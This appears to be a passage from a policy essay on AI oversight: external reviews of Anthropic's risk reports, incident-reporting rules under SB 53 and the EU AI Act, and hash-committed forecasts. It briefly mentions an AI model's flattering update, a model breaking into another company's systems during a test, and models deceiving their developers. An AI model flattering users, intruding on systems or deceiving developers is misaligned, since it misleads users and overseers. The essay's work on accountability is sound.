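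METR handled this better than most reviewers could. It had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

An earlier review shows the value of outside access. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted from its own research that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.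 For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants and some results of its internal monitoring, which readers of the public report did not have.

Anthropic's rules for required reviews go further than most voluntary schemes. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, publish their findings and assess whether the public redactions were justified. Anthropic must also disclose that each redaction exists, and share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. The weakness is that Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies judge whether a model has crossed the threshold for a required review and whether the redactions are important. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases,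 but outsiders can't.

### Incident reports

Companies choose what to publish about most incidents. OpenAI described the suspected causes of its flattering update in some detail, as did Anthropic in its reports on its security tests, and Anthropic's second report included experiments that overturned the first. Neither company had to publish this much detail, and another developer could have said only that it had fixed the issue.

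California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, as certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models deceiving their developer in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk. An incident in which a model broke into another company's systems during a test and injured nobody would usually not qualify. The report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and say whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to give a cause, and the public has no right to see the report.

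The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to supply a root cause analysis, including the inputs and failed safeguards that contributed to the incident. The code does not require them to test that analysis, so a company could comply with an explanation fitted to the events afterwards. The reports go to regulators rather than the public.

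Regulators could learn much more from the same form by also asking what the company observed when it removed the suspected cause, and what it expects to see over the next six months if its explanation is right. The answers would also help people who forecast incidents. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the likelihood of AI harm events, and scorers can resolve such questions only if someone discloses what happened.

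### The costs

Secrecy is the most serious obstacle, but a company can register a forecast without revealing it. It runs the document through a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. Changing a single comma would produce a different string, so when the company later releases the document, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. The document should include random characters, or rivals could guess likely forecasts and check whether their strings match. A dishonest company could still register ten contradictory forecasts and reveal only the successful one. To prevent this, companies should number their entries and commit to releasing every document by a fixed date. Anthropic could have registered the expectations behind its November decision this way.

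Forecasters can also game a record by choosing easy questions. Someone who registers 50 events that each have a 98% chance of happening, and forecasts 98% every time, can expect an average Brier score of about 0.02. Another forecaster who takes on questions where the baseline is 50% might score 0.16. The first score looks much better, but the baseline would have done equally well on those questions. On the harder questions the baseline scores 0.25, which is 0.09 worse than the second forecaster. Records should therefore report the improvement over the baseline. Companies could still influence the outcome, for example by delaying a model until it reaches the forecast score. That is a reason to have outsiders choose some of the questions.

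Registering a forecast takes time that engineers sometimes don't have. OpenAI was right to change GPT-4o's instructions on the first night instead of waiting for an experiment. Engineers can repair a dangerous fault before they settle its cause, as long as they keep the logs and a copy of the faulty version for later tests. Before applying the fix, an engineer can take a minute to add two predictions to the incident log, such as "bad answers should fall from 5% to below 1% by Monday" and "complaints from users on unaffected servers should stay the same". If the second prediction turns out to be wrong, the team knows to keep looking for the cause.
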